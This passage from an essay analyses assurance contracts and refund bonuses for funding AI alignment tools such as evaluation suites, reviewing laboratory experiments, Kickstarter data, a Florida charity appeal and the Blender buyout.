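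Suppose 100 people are each asked for $10,000 towards a $1 million dataset that is worth $20,000 to each of them. If the dataset is useless at $990,000, someone who withholds her money when everyone else pays saves $10,000 but loses $20,000 in value. But suppose the dataset's value rises steadily from nothing at $800,000 of funding to the full amount at $1.2 million, and the organiser will spend whatever it receives. Withholding $10,000 then loses her only one-fortieth of the full value, or $500, so she keeps her money, and everyone else does the same.

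An organiser could restore the jump by refusing to spend anything unless pledges reach $1 million, so the objection is too strong if the organiser can be trusted to honour the contract. It has more force in practice, because an organiser with $990,000 in pledges could make a dataset that is nearly as good and would be foolish to send the money back, and pledgers know it. The same doubt about whether the project would really be cancelled arose with the six labs, but it is worse here because the organiser can carry on without a new contract by making the dataset slightly smaller.

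Buterin and colleagues extend the criticism to private values, citing Mailath and Postlewaite. Even if the good itself has a sharp threshold, a pledger who does not know what the others will do expects her pledge to change the odds of funding only slightly. Among 10,000 people, her pledge has less than a 1% chance of deciding the outcome. They still suggest adding an assurance contract, with a bonus if necessary, to their own scheme for matching small donations when a project is of little use until it is nearly fully funded.

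Few alignment tools have a natural jump. Red-team prompts and evaluation tasks can be written one at a time, and a suite with 180 tests is nearly as useful as one with 200. Training a reference model is the clearest exception, but even there the organiser could train a smaller model or drop the largest one from a suite like Pythia. A contract for a reference model would be more convincing if the research needed a particular size, for instance because the behaviour being studied does not appear in smaller models.

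A good can also have some value at every level of funding and jump in value at a threshold. *No Refund, No Problem* (2025) reports an experiment with a good of this kind, in which almost all groups reached the threshold. People may therefore be less sensitive to the shape of the value curve than the theory implies, at least when there is a jump to aim for.

### What selfish pledgers leave out

These models assume that people care only about their own use of the good and their own money. That poorly describes the donors who rescued Inspect Evals, which others would use too. Leaving out conscience matters more as the crowd grows, because the amount people give from conscience grows in proportion to the crowd, unlike the amount they give because their contribution might decide whether the good is funded. If one in fifty of 10,000 people gave 0.5 because they thought it right, those 200 people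 would raise 100 in total, five times what the contract could raise from 10,000 selfish people.

Buterin and colleagues observe that charities relying on moral and social motives are often very effective in relatively small groups, but that outside such groups donors' desire for status can undermine them. Many people in the AI safety field know one another, so these motives may work there, but it would be a mistake to count on them among the wider public that benefits from safer models.

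Status can help an organiser, though, because a published list of pledgers gives each of them credit that people who refuse do not get. If being on the list were worth only 0.02 to each of 10,000 people, the organiser could charge each of them 0.02 and collect 200, ten times what the contract would raise without the list. A company might value the credit more than an individual would, especially if its customers or regulators were likely to notice that its name was missing.

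Many people are also conditional cooperators, who give more readily when they expect others to give. A threshold has an extra value for them that the private-value model leaves out, because it guarantees that they won't be paying alone. In data from an experiment by Cason and colleagues, Damle and Gujar point to participants who kept pledging after they could no longer earn a bonus. They take this as a sign that people's beliefs about a project change as they watch the total rise. They plotted only a couple of participants, so this illustrates the effect without measuring it.

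Uncertainty about other people's values may also do less harm in practice than in theory. *The Effect of Incomplete Information in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment* compared groups whose members knew one another's values with groups whose members had only limited information, and found no significant difference in how often they funded the good or how much they gave. But the square-root result is mildest in small groups, so a laboratory-sized experiment cannot show what would happen with 10,000 people.

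The model also assumes that each person knows what the good is worth to her, but someone asked to fund an evaluation suite that does not exist yet has to guess whether it will be any good. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) argue in *Signaling Quality* that a refund bonus can help her judge. Offering a bonus is cheaper for an organiser with a strong project, who is less likely to have to pay it, so pledgers can treat the offer as a sign of quality. This works only if the organiser is risking its own money. A bonus funded by a philanthropist would instead reflect the philanthropist's opinion of the project, which could also be useful, but a nonprofit that cannot afford to lose the money would have no way to vouch for its own work.

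These contracts look most promising for alignment tools with a few large users whose needs are easy to estimate. An organiser who appeals to a crowd should assume that most of the money will come from people who already want to help. They should base the threshold on what the work costs, rather than on how many pledges would make each person pivotal.

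## Laboratory experiments

Economists test assurance contracts in experiments with paid participants. The experimenter tells each participant how much an imaginary project is worth to her, and pays her that amount if her group raises enough money for it. The experimenter chooses these values and therefore knows which projects a group should fund, which nobody knows for a real evaluation suite.

### Thresholds and plain refunds

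In an early test by Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker, published in 1989, participants contributed more when the threshold was higher, but their groups also missed it more often, and the extra contributions faded as they repeated the game. Ramzi Suleiman and Amnon Rapoport got a similar result in 1992 from groups of five with 25 tokens between them. When the threshold was 10 tokens, participants contributed 53% of their tokens. When it was 20, they contributed 73%, but the groups' success rate fell from 85% to 39%. A more ambitious target may therefore attract more pledges but also fail more often, in which case the organiser has to return them.

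Bagnoli and McKee (1991), in *Voluntary Contribution Games*, tested the prediction that a group will fund any worthwhile project if pledges are refunded when the total falls short of a threshold. Participants knew the threshold and everyone's income and valuation of the project, and the results supported the prediction. But every group had refunds, so the experiment could not show how much the refunds mattered. Several groups also played at the same time and could compare their contributions, which may have made them compete.

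In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) compared games with and without refunds, running one group at a time. Each group of ten Canadian students had 100 tokens between them and had to raise 25, 50 or 75. The table shows how often groups succeeded, averaged over the project values tested both with and without refunds.

| Threshold | Rounds funded without a refund | Rounds funded with a refund |
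|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 36% | 36% |
| 50 tokens | 14% | 38% |
| 75 tokens | 8% | 29% |

These estimates are rough because each comes from only three to ten groups, but refunds seem to matter most when a project needs a large share of the group's money. Groups also failed differently with and without refunds. At a threshold of 75, two of the three groups without refunds were raising fewer than 4 tokens a round by the end, while all four groups with refunds were still pledging between 66 and 76.

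Two of those four groups faced a project worth 100 tokens in total. They pledged an average of about 70 tokens a round but reached 75 in only 5 of 50 rounds. The refund addressed the fear of wasting tokens but didn't determine who would supply the last few.

*Predicting Efficiency in Threshold Public Good Games* (Alberti, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2021) puts the usual success rate in threshold experiments at 30% to 70%. The paper analyses games in which five people together had to raise 125, and each gained 50 if they succeeded. The groups differed in how much money their members started with.

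| Money per person | Group's money as a multiple of the threshold | Success with a refund | Success without a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2.8 | 65% | 61% |
| 55 | 2.2 | 55% | 50% |
| 30 | 1.2 | 61% | 16% |

The refund made a large difference only in the bottom row. There, four people who gave everything they had would raise only 120, so one refusal would make the project fail. An equal share was 25 of each person's 30, so without a refund each person risked losing most of her money if any of the other four refused.

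Refunds also changed how people reacted to failure. Among participants without a refund, 47% cut their next contribution after a failed round that they could not profitably have rescued alone, and 25% raised it. With a refund, only 17% cut it and 38% raised it, so one failure tends to lead to another when there are no refunds.

Alberti and colleagues estimate from simulations based on these reactions that a refund matters when the group's money is less than about 1.6 times the threshold. They think groups with more money fail mainly because they cannot coordinate on who pays what. AI companies could pay for an evaluation suite thousands of times over, so by this measure a plain refund would add little to a contract between them. But the person who decides whether to pledge may control a safety budget of only a few million dollars, and a $2 million pledge would use up most of it. A refund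 should matter more to that person, and to a small foundation or nonprofit.

In *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, Croson and Marks (2000) reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones. They found that people contribute more when the step return, which is the project's total value to the group divided by the threshold, is higher. Cadsby and Maynes's sessions without refunds fit this pattern. With a threshold of 50 tokens, groups funded a project worth 75 in none of 50 rounds and a project worth 400 in 24 of 50.

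The hypothetical evaluation suite for six labs is worth $18 million and costs $12 million, so its step return is only 1.5. One of Cadsby and Maynes's groups had the same step return, with a refund, and succeeded in 7 of 25 rounds, although in theory all 25 were worth funding.

The experiment in *No Refund, No Problem*, where contributions had some value even below the threshold, gives the least support for refunds. Automatic refunds raised average contributions only slightly, and refunds that participants could choose to take after a failure did relatively poorly. But nearly all groups reached the threshold anyway, so the experiment is a weak test of whether refunds would help when people are reluctant to fund a tool.

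### The first tests of refund bonuses

Cason and Zubrickas (2017) ran the first laboratory test of refund bonuses. Participants pledged once, without seeing what the others did, and the experimenters varied the size of the group, the size of the bonus and what people knew about one another. Participants responded to the bonuses broadly as Zubrickas's theory predicts, but they made systematic errors. The errors fitted a model in which people usually choose the better option but err more often when an error costs them little money.

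In 2019 the same two economists turned to campaigns in which pledges build up over time, as they do on Kickstarter. They paid a bonus on any pledge, whenever it was made, and varied the number of projects seeking money. Someone who has already pledged will collect a bonus if the campaign fails, so she has less reason to add the money that would save it. This problem doesn't show up in a single round of pledging, but in a longer campaign it can make pledges build up slowly even when everyone wants the project.

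### Ten students and two minutes

Cason and colleagues tried to fix this in their 2021 experiment by paying bonuses only on early pledges. Groups of ten students at Purdue University had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. The computer drew each student's value for the project at random between 20 and 100 and showed it only to her. The average project was therefore worth 600 to the group, and none was worth less than 469. Students could pledge as often as they liked but could not withdraw a pledge. Their screens showed every pledge and the running total.

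Some campaigns offered no bonus. Others promised each student a bonus if the campaign failed, equal to 20% of either all her pledges or only those she made in the first minute.

| Refund bonus | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns | Average raised in the first minute | Students who gave nothing to failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86.2 | 164 | 22% |
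| 20% on all pledges | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29.0 | 165 | 8% |
| 20% on first-minute pledges | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 49.8 | 234 | 8% |

Both kinds of bonus raised the success rate by more than chance would easily explain, but the difference between the two could be chance. When Cason and colleagues adjusted for the value of the projects and other differences between campaigns, the estimated gains fell from 17 to 12 percentage points for the bonus on all pledges and from 23.5 to 19 for the early bonus.

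The shortfalls suggest that bonuses worked by keeping students from giving up on a campaign. Failed campaigns usually missed the threshold by a wide margin when there was no bonus, but came within a tenth of it on average when there was a bonus on all pledges.

Cason and colleagues also recorded when each campaign reached the point where a single student would gain by paying the whole remaining amount. Without a bonus, 65% of campaigns reached it, compared with 94% with a bonus on all pledges and 89% with the early bonus. But the bonus on all pledges did not help campaigns finish after that point. The ratio of successes to campaigns that reached it was 67% with no bonus, 65% with a bonus on all pledges and 75% with the early bonus.

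This matches the theory for a few funders fairly well, since the pledgers still had to settle who would pay the last part. With a bonus on all pledges, half of the campaigns that reached the decisive point did so in the last ten seconds. With the early bonus, campaigns typically reached it with about a minute left, which gave students time to stop waiting for one another.

The laboratory results give less support to the tiny bonuses that the theory allows. Campaigns succeeded 49% of the time with an early bonus of 10% instead of 20%, not much above the 43.5% with no bonus. They succeeded 63% of the time with a fixed bonus of 6 for anyone who pledged at least 30, and 50% of the time with a fixed bonus of 3. Each of these variants was tested on only four groups, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a token bonus will probably not help much.

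The comparison may overstate the benefit of bonuses. Two projects were always open at once, and every campaign without a bonus ran beside one that offered 20%. Students were much more likely to make their first pledge to a project with an early bonus than to one with none, so some of the gap may come from bonus campaigns drawing attention away from their rivals. That advantage would disappear if every organiser offered a bonus. It is unlikely to explain the whole gain, however, because Cason and colleagues found that the rival project's bonus usually had no significant effect, and the 43.5% success rate without a bonus is within the normal range for threshold experiments.

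The groups of five that Alberti and colleagues studied succeeded 55% to 65% of the time with a plain refund, and their projects were also worth twice the threshold. Those groups were smaller and everyone valued the project equally, which presumably made it easier to settle on a fair share. Organisers who can gather a few funders with similar needs may gain as much from that as from a bonus.

### Why early pledges might matter

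Fundraisers have long believed that a campaign needs a strong start. Cason and colleagues show that one explanation, that early money makes later money more useful by bringing the target closer, fails for an assurance contract if people care only about their own payoffs.

Suppose a project costs 300 and is worth 600 to a group of students, for a gain of 300. Once some students have pledged 100, the group needs only 200 more, but it is also willing to pay only 500 more. The gain from raising the rest is 500 minus 200, which is still 300. If pledges were nonrefundable, the students who made them would treat that money as lost and be willing to pay up to the project's full value again. An assurance contract refunds them if the campaign fails, so they count their pledges as part of the price.

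Cason and colleagues prove that, in their model, all equilibria with some chance of success are equally likely to succeed, regardless of when pledges arrive. The proof covers strategies that depend only on the sums pledged, the time left and each person's value. They argue that if a slow start still hurts a campaign, people must be taking it as a sign of how others will behave.

On this reading, most participants are conditional cooperators. Cason and colleagues cite a review of 18 public-goods experiments that classified 62% of contributors this way. A student who sees few pledges in the first minute decides that the others are free riding and stops pledging. Her threat to stop is credible because, without a bonus, nobody pledging is also an equilibrium.

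The campaigns without a bonus fit this account. When others had pledged little in the first minute, students were significantly less likely to pledge in the second. Those who did pledge also tended to give less, though that difference could be due to chance. With the early bonus, students kept pledging after it had expired, and the number of successful campaigns rose from about 252 at the halfway point to about 317 at the end.

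Conditional cooperation is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not establish it. The experimenters controlled the bonus rules but not how quickly each group started. A group whose members happened to draw low values might both start slowly and fail for that reason, and a project's total value did strongly predict its success. The cleanest test compares the two 20% bonuses, because only one of them led people to pledge earlier. The difference in their success rates, 67.0% against 60.5%, was not statistically significant.

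The success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each round under every bonus rule, as students learned to hold back their pledges until the last few seconds. A contract for upkeep would need the same funders to pledge again every few years, and they too might learn to wait, although they would have longer than the students' two minutes to notice the problem.

### What the bonuses cost

A bonus sponsor's expected cost is the failure rate multiplied by the bonus on qualifying pledges, and it can be calculated from the published results.

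| | 20% on all pledges | 20% on first-minute pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that failed | 39.5% | 33.0% |
| Average qualifying pledges in a failed campaign | 271 | 198 |
| Average bonus paid after a failure | 54 | 40 |
| Estimated cost per campaign | 21.4 | 13.1 |
| Cost reported by Cason and colleagues | 21.4 | 12.8 |

The sponsor therefore spends about 7% of the threshold per campaign if every pledge qualifies, and a little over 4% if only early pledges do. These estimates are close to the reported averages.

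Many of these campaigns would have succeeded without a bonus, so a sponsor might care more about the cost of each additional success. Over 100 campaigns, the early bonus costs about 1,280 and produces between 19 and 23.5 more funded projects, depending on whether one uses the adjusted gain. That is 54 to 68 for each extra project, compared with 126 to 177 for the bonus on all pledges and 300 for funding a project outright. Both bonuses are therefore cheaper than full funding, provided that real funders behave like these students.

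The averages would be less reassuring to a sponsor who backs a single campaign, because it would pay either nothing or, if the campaign failed, an average of 13% to 18% of the threshold. It would need to hold nearly 20% of the threshold in reserve. For a $12 million evaluation suite, a failed campaign would cost the sponsor about $1.6 million with the early bonus and $2.2 million with the other bonus.

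Cason and colleagues also asked whether an organiser could finance the bonuses from successful campaigns. If the project costs 273 to deliver and the threshold is 300, the organiser keeps the difference. The organiser would then make 15.4 per campaign with no bonus, 16.4 with the early bonus and only 3.1 with the bonus on all pledges. The early bonus pays for itself, but the gain of 1.0 over no bonus is much smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

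These returns include the excess that students accidentally pledged above the threshold in the final rush, which averaged about 17 in successful campaigns with the early bonus. A nonprofit would probably return this excess or spend it on the project. To cover the early bonuses without this excess, an organiser would have to set the threshold about 19 above the cost, a surcharge of roughly 7%. The funders would in effect be insuring one another against failure, but an organiser who ran only one campaign could still go broke if it failed.

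### Bonuses as a sign of quality

In the 2021 experiment, every project was worth funding. In 2024, Cason and colleagues included bad projects to test whether offering a bonus helps people recognise good ones. They put students into groups of two organisers and two investors. A project went ahead only if both investors put in $1 each. A good project returned $3 to each investor and a bad one returned nothing, while an investor who stayed out received a safe return of $1.50.

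Organisers knew whether their projects were good, but investors had only a 25% chance of being warned about a bad one. In some sessions, organisers could promise $1 to anyone who invested alone, and had to pay it from their own $1.50 for the round. In the other sessions, the computer assigned bonuses at random, so a bonus carried no information about the project's quality.

Good projects were funded 45.9% of the time when organisers chose whether to offer a bonus, but only 17.5% of the time when the computer chose. Bad projects were funded about 13% of the time in both cases. Organisers offered a bonus on 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones, so investors were right to treat the offer as a sign, though an imperfect one, that a project was good.

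Random bonuses misled investors who had not been warned. These investors backed 59% of projects with a bonus and 24% of those without one, even though the bonuses were unrelated to quality. They earned $1.99 on average from the projects with a bonus, less than the $2.50 they would have had by not investing. Bad projects were funded 21% of the time with a random bonus and 6% of the time without one. A philanthropist who paid for bonuses without first checking the projects could mislead funders in the same way.

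Organisers also offered bonuses too rarely. Those with good projects earned $2.39 when they offered one and $1.65 when they did not, yet they offered none 30% of the time. Cason and colleagues suggest that risk aversion or unfamiliarity may explain this. A nonprofit with a few months' money in the bank is likely to hesitate more than students risking a dollar that the experimenter has just given them.

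The projects in this experiment were investments rather than public goods, because people who didn't contribute got none of the return. The experiment is good evidence that a freely chosen bonus can convey information, but it cannot show how a bonus affects people who could use the evaluation suite without paying.

### Holding out

The 2026 experiment on asset owners who can gain by refusing to sell tests a situation closer to that temptation. In each round, the owners decided whether to accept an offer, and the sale went through only if enough of them agreed. According to Marginal Revolution, by the second half of the sessions a refund bonus had raised agreements to sell by 35%, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often.

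When several people must all agree, a modest change in each one's willingness can greatly change the chance of success. If two owners must both accept and they decide independently, a 35% rise in each one's chance of accepting raises the chance of a deal by 82%. Likewise, if each funder becomes slightly less willing, the organiser's chance of success falls by a larger proportion.

The result is directly relevant to contracts that do not need everybody to join. The benefit was clear in the later rounds, after people had learned how the game worked, which is encouraging. But "nearly twice as often" could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%, and the difference would matter a lot to an organiser.

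### Students, small stakes and no firms

Tabarrok wrote of refund bonuses on Marginal Revolution in August 2026 that "they work!", which is fair for laboratory campaigns. However, Cason and Zubrickas co-authored all five bonus experiments, and Tabarrok and Zubrickas designed the contracts being tested. The 2021 results also reuse some earlier data, since eight of the thirteen groups that had a bonus on all pledges came from the 2019 study. An independent attempt to replicate the results would add more than another variation by the same team.

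The participants in the 2021 and 2024 experiments were students, and the stakes were small. In 2021, 50 experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, so the whole threshold came to $6. A student's typical contribution to a successful campaign was about 60 cents, and the 20% bonus on it would have been 12 cents. People may take more care over $2 million. They may also bargain harder, since holding out for a smaller share would then save enough to justify paying a lawyer.

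Cason and colleagues deliberately chose easy cases, projects worth about twice their cost, to separate coordination from the question of whether a project deserves money. An organiser who is unsure of demand will sometimes launch a campaign that ought to fail, and the sponsor will then pay more bonuses than the 4% estimate implies. The students also knew exactly what each project was worth to them, while a lab asked to fund a red-team dataset has to guess.

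The experimenters paid the bonuses in 2021, so students had no reason to doubt that the money existed or to resent paying for someone else's bonus. More importantly, a failed project could not be revived. No foundation made up the shortfall, and no organiser came back the next day with a smaller version. The experiments therefore tested contracts in which the threat to abandon an underfunded project was fully believable, the condition a real organiser of alignment tools would find hardest to meet.

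The students in the 2021 campaigns could see one another's pledges but could not talk, which probably made success harder. In a 1977 game without a threshold, run by Robyn Dawes, Jeanne McTavish and Harriet Shaklee, the contribution rate was 31% without discussion and 71% with it. A handful of labs could discuss a fair division of the cost before anyone signed, though their lawyers might limit what they said. Larger groups may not find cooperation much harder. Cason and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which groups of ten found it about as difficult as groups of 40 or 100, though a crowd can number in the thousands.

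The players were students rather than firms, and each decided alone and could pledge her own money with a click. Pledging is harder for a company because it involves legal reviews and budget meetings. Even without those obstacles, the students left more than half of their campaigns unfunded when there was no bonus.

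## Crowdfunding records and field experiments

Kickstarter has run assurance contracts with strangers' own money since 2009. Its records cover more than 680,000 campaigns, with larger stakes than the roughly 60 cents that the Purdue students typically gave. But most of these campaigns sell a product. The largest so far, according to Kickstarter's *A Year in Review* (2025), was for a printer. People who didn't pledge got no printer, so free riding was impossible, and backers only had to worry that too few others would order one. An open evaluation suite does allow free riding, because people who don't pledge can still download it.

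### Kickstarter's record

By January 2026, 42.74% of finished Kickstarter campaigns had reached their targets, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Kickstarter Statistics (2026)* (2026), which copies Kickstarter's running totals. The figure was 36% in October 2018 and 41.39% in the spring of 2024. It changes slowly because it covers every finished campaign since the site began. Subtracting the 2024 totals from the 2026 totals gives about 35,300 successes and 27,500 failures, a success rate of 56% for that period. Creators may have learned to gather an audience before they launch, or the less promising ones may have stopped trying.

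The 2024 edition of Kickstarter's *Stats* sorts the failures by how close they came.

| Share of target raised | Failed campaigns | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56,362 | 15% |
| 1% to 20% | 238,871 | 66% |
| 21% to 40% | 37,997 | 10% |
| 41% to 60% | 17,096 | 5% |
| 61% to 80% | 7,498 | 2% |
| 81% to 99% | 6,622 | 2% |

Four in five failed Kickstarter projects raised a fifth of their target or less. In the student campaigns run by Cason and colleagues, the average failure raised about 70% of the threshold even without a bonus, but those projects were all worth funding and everyone who stood to benefit saw them on a screen. Many Kickstarter projects presumably fail because few people want them or have heard of them, and an assurance contract solves neither problem.

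Yaseen Mowzer, a programmer who later built a site for refund bonuses, was more hopeful. In his 2023 essay, *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, he points out that 79% of Kickstarter projects that pass 20% of their target go on to succeed, and suggests that a bonus could get projects past that mark and double the number funded. But passing 20% is mostly a sign that people want the project. If a bonus had rescued every failed campaign that got past 20%, the success rate in 2024 would have been 53% instead of 41%. To double the rate, bonuses would also have had to rescue many campaigns that raised almost nothing. That could happen if backers stayed away only because they expected those campaigns to fail, but we can't tell from the totals how often this is the case.

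Bonuses on these failures would at least have been cheap. Unsuccessful campaigns had attracted $610 million in pledges, or about $1,700 each, so a 20% bonus would have cost the average failed creator around $330. But the cost would rise once people knew about the bonus, because speculators would look for hopeless campaigns, where a pledge would earn 20% in a month. They would have to stop well short of the target or risk having to pay for the project, but until then the running total would no longer show how many people wanted it.

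Journalism is the Kickstarter category closest to a public good, since many of its projects produce articles that anyone can read. By 2024 only 23.5% of journalism campaigns had succeeded. This low rate is not clear evidence of free riding, because technology campaigns, which mostly sell gadgets, succeeded at nearly the same rate, 23.3%. The two categories differ more in how much their successful projects raised. Of those projects, 225 in technology and none in journalism raised $1 million or more.

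Most successful campaigns are small. About two-thirds of those on the 2024 page had raised less than $10,000. Only 813 out of 257,336 had raised $1 million, and 761 of those were games, designs or technology. TCF's *Q1 2026 Crowdfunding Report* (2026), from an agency that runs such campaigns, puts the median at $7,060 and the top ten campaigns' share of all the money raised at more than half. Fewer than one in twenty successful Kickstarter projects has raised $100,000, and those that did usually promised each backer something to keep. By comparison, fully maintaining Inspect Evals costs about £360,000 a year, and the computing for a suite like Pythia costs about $1.1 million.

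### When the organiser may keep the money

Indiegogo has let creators choose between all-or-nothing funding and keeping whatever they raise, even if the campaign misses its target. Douglas Cumming, Gaël Leboeuf and Armin Schwienbacher compared the two kinds of campaign there and found that the all-or-nothing ones set larger goals and were more likely to meet them. The threshold may have reassured backers, but the difference could also reflect which creators chose each rule. A creator who is confident of reaching the target gives up little by accepting all-or-nothing funding. Somebody who could do useful work with half the money would sensibly choose to keep whatever comes in.

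Neither rule protects backers from a creator who takes the money and fails to deliver. *9% of Funded Kickstarter Projects End Up Failing* (Luckerson, 2015) bases its figure on data released by Kickstarter. A refund bonus may make this problem worse. An organiser who promises one loses money if the campaign misses its target, but perhaps only reputation if the product is poor, so the safest course is to set a target too low to pay for the job.

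### A computer for Florida

The best evidence on refunds outside the laboratory comes from a charity appeal. In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) ran an experiment using a University of Central Florida appeal for a new environmental policy centre. In late 1999 they wrote to 3,000 households with incomes above $70,000 and a record of giving to charity, randomly divided into six groups of 500. Each group's letter asked for help to buy a $3,000 computer and said that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price, known as seed money. The university told three groups that it would refund their gifts if the group did not raise the rest, and told the other three that the centre would then spend the money on its other costs.

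| Seed money | Still needed | Raised without a refund | Raised with a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $2,700 | $202 | $379 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $805 | $863 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

Raising seed money from the lowest level to the highest increased the share of households that gave from 3.7% to 8.2% and the average gift from about $15 to about $40. Only the two groups with $2,000 of seed money reached their targets.

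Seed money helped the groups that had refunds about as much as it helped the others. This doesn't fit the theory that seed money works by ruling out the equilibrium in which nobody gives, because a refund should do that on its own. List and Lucking-Reiley prefer the explanation that people take a large early gift as a sign that the cause is sound. People may also have inferred from it what sort of gift was expected. The experiment can't separate these effects from the simpler effect that groups with more seed money had less left to raise.

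The timing of a sponsor's gift mattered a good deal. When the sponsor gave $2,000 at the start, each group added about $1,630, enough to buy the computer with $630 left over. A sponsor who gave $300 at the start and filled the gap at the end would have paid about $2,710 in total for the same computer. The advantage of giving early might have been larger if donors had known the sponsor would fill the gap. But the extra $1,700 of seed money brought in only about $1,340 of extra gifts, so a charity that has to find the seed money itself will not make a profit on the increase. For the $12 million evaluation suite, seed money covering two-thirds of the price would be $8 million, a large sum that would make the sponsor the main funder.

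Refunds raised total gifts by 21%, entirely through larger gifts rather than more givers. Much of this modest gain came from one $250 gift in the group with a refund and $2,000 of seed money. No other gift in the experiment exceeded $100. Without the $250 gift, the gain from refunds would have been 11%.

Promising refunds did not change whether the centre got its computer at any level of seed money, but it reduced the amount the centre could keep. The university had to return the cheques from two of the three refund groups, which left $1,775, compared with $2,492 from the three groups without refunds. A charity that expects to fall short of its target may therefore end up with less money if it promises refunds.

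List and Lucking-Reiley have a good explanation for why refunds mattered less here than in some laboratory games. In laboratory games without refunds, contributions are usually lost if the total falls short of the threshold, whereas the centre would have found another use for them. Most nonprofits that maintain alignment tools could also use the money for something else.

The appeal also shows how expensive it is to reach strangers, since it lost more than $1,000 after the mailing list, printing, postage and labour. That was better than average for a mailing to people who had never given to the cause, which by one estimate normally cost $2 for every new dollar raised. Charities accept such losses because some new donors give again. Two weeks earlier, the same researchers had written to another 3,000 people from the list on behalf of a charity for veterans, offering donors $2,400 in lottery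 prizes, and raised $188. The causes and letters differed, so the comparison proves little about prizes, but it does show that a financial inducement doesn't guarantee a response.

### Green electricity and surplus money

In 1995 Niagara Mohawk, an electricity company in upstate New York, started a programme called Green Choice. Customers agreed to pay a fixed extra fee on each month's bill for a year. If enough of them subscribed, the company would build a renewable energy project, and if not, it would abandon the plan and return the fees. A contract like this suits recurring costs better than a single appeal does. Cleaner air is a public good because customers who refused to pay would breathe it too.

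*Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good* (Marks and Croson, 1998) describes the programme's rules but not its sign-up figures, so it is better evidence of how to design a contract than of whether people will join. Pledging was easy because customers already had an account and paid a monthly bill, so they only had to opt in, without arranging a separate payment. A company that sells computing to AI researchers could offer its customers a similar opt-in fee to help fund an evaluation library.

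Niagara Mohawk also had to decide what to do if it collected more than it needed. Marks and Croson tested three rules in the laboratory, with twelve groups of five students who played 25 rounds each. Each group needed 125 tokens, and any surplus was either lost, returned in proportion to what each student had put in, or spent on more benefits for the group. Groups were most likely to contribute exactly 125 tokens when the surplus was lost, because students then got nothing for overpaying. Contributions varied most when the surplus bought further benefits. List and Lucking-Reiley cite this last rule as having raised the most money in total, and used it in Florida.

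A software project could spend any surplus on the next year's upkeep. Niagara Mohawk moved to a similar arrangement, planting trees with its excess. Promising to save the surplus for maintenance would cost the organiser nothing and would reassure generous pledgers that their money wasn't wasted. It would also slightly weaken the threshold, since every pledge would then buy something whether or not it was needed to reach the target.

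### Research and free software

Experiment, a site launched in 2012 as Microryza, comes closer than Kickstarter to paying for public goods. It raises money for scientific research on an all-or-nothing basis, and backers receive only progress reports from the researchers, not a product. Henry Sauermann, Chiara Franzoni and Kourosh Shafi analysed more than 700 of its campaigns in 2019. Students and junior researchers were more likely to succeed than senior scientists, and a researcher's publications had little to do with whether a campaign succeeded.

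The projects typically needed a few thousand dollars, enough to pay for a new set of red-team prompts or a student's summer of work on one test. Covering a year's upkeep of Inspect Evals would take about a hundred campaigns of $5,000, and someone would have to run each one. Publications were only weakly linked to success, perhaps because backers respond to enthusiasm, or to friends, whom students can ask more easily. In either case, a crowd would be a poor judge of whether an evaluation measures what its makers intend, and an organiser would need some other way to vouch for it.

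Blender is still the best example of a large sum raised quickly for open software. Not a Number, the Dutch company that developed the 3D graphics program, closed in 2002, leaving its investors with the code. Ton Roosendaal, Blender's original author, persuaded them to release it for a single payment of €100,000. He opened a public campaign that July and raised the money in seven weeks. Blender has been free software since that October.

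This was a real public good, so anybody could have waited for others to pay, but several conditions helped. The program already existed, so donors could judge its quality, and many of them used it for their own work. The investors had set a price, so €90,000 would have bought nothing. Most importantly, donors could believe that the investors would refuse to sell for less, because, unlike most maintainers, they had no affection for the project. The campaign also had to pay only for the code, not for its maintenance.

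An organiser could look for similar opportunities in AI safety, such as when a company shuts down or drops an internal testing tool and would release the code for a fee. These may not be common.

Campaigns for new work on open software have had mixed results. Krita, a free painting program, and Magit, a tool programmers use to manage versions of their code, both reached their Kickstarter targets. Akira, a proposed design program for Linux, raised 38% of its goal. In an essay, Mowzer offers to bet that a refund bonus would have saved it. A bonus would certainly have given people a reason to pledge, but the difference may be that Krita and Magit had users who wanted improvements to something they opened every day, while Akira's backers had to imagine a program they might use later. An organiser with a working evaluation suite should find it easier to raise money than one with only a specification.

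### Refund bonuses in public

Very few people have offered refund bonuses outside the laboratory. Mowzer's essay knew of four attempts, and his own campaign made a fifth.

| Project | Money involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to the Center for Election Science, a voting reform charity | $300 from 20 people | Succeeded |
| Book review | $200 | Failed, with nine of ten pledges |
| Dark mode for the website Manifold | $2,500 in play money | Failed |
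| House dinner in Berkeley | $700 | Failed |
| A month's work on a site for such contracts | $629 | Raised nearly three times the target |

Two successes in five says almost nothing about bonuses, since it is about what Kickstarter manages without them. The details are more useful.

Arjun Panickssery made the book-review offer in January 2023. Anyone could send him $20. If at least ten people did so, he would write a review of Steven Pinker's *The Sense of Style*, and if fewer did, he would send each of them $25. Traders on a prediction market put the chance of success at 90%. Nine people paid, and he gave each of them back the $20 and a $5 bonus, a total cost to him of $45. (The essay gives the price as $25, which was the sum he returned.)

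Panickssery thought some of the nine had joined for the novelty or because they expected the offer to fail, though nobody knows how many. If several were speculating, the near miss exaggerates demand for the review, and the contract had the same problem that speculators would cause on Kickstarter. He also noticed afterwards that a review isn't necessarily a public good, since he could have emailed it only to the people who paid.

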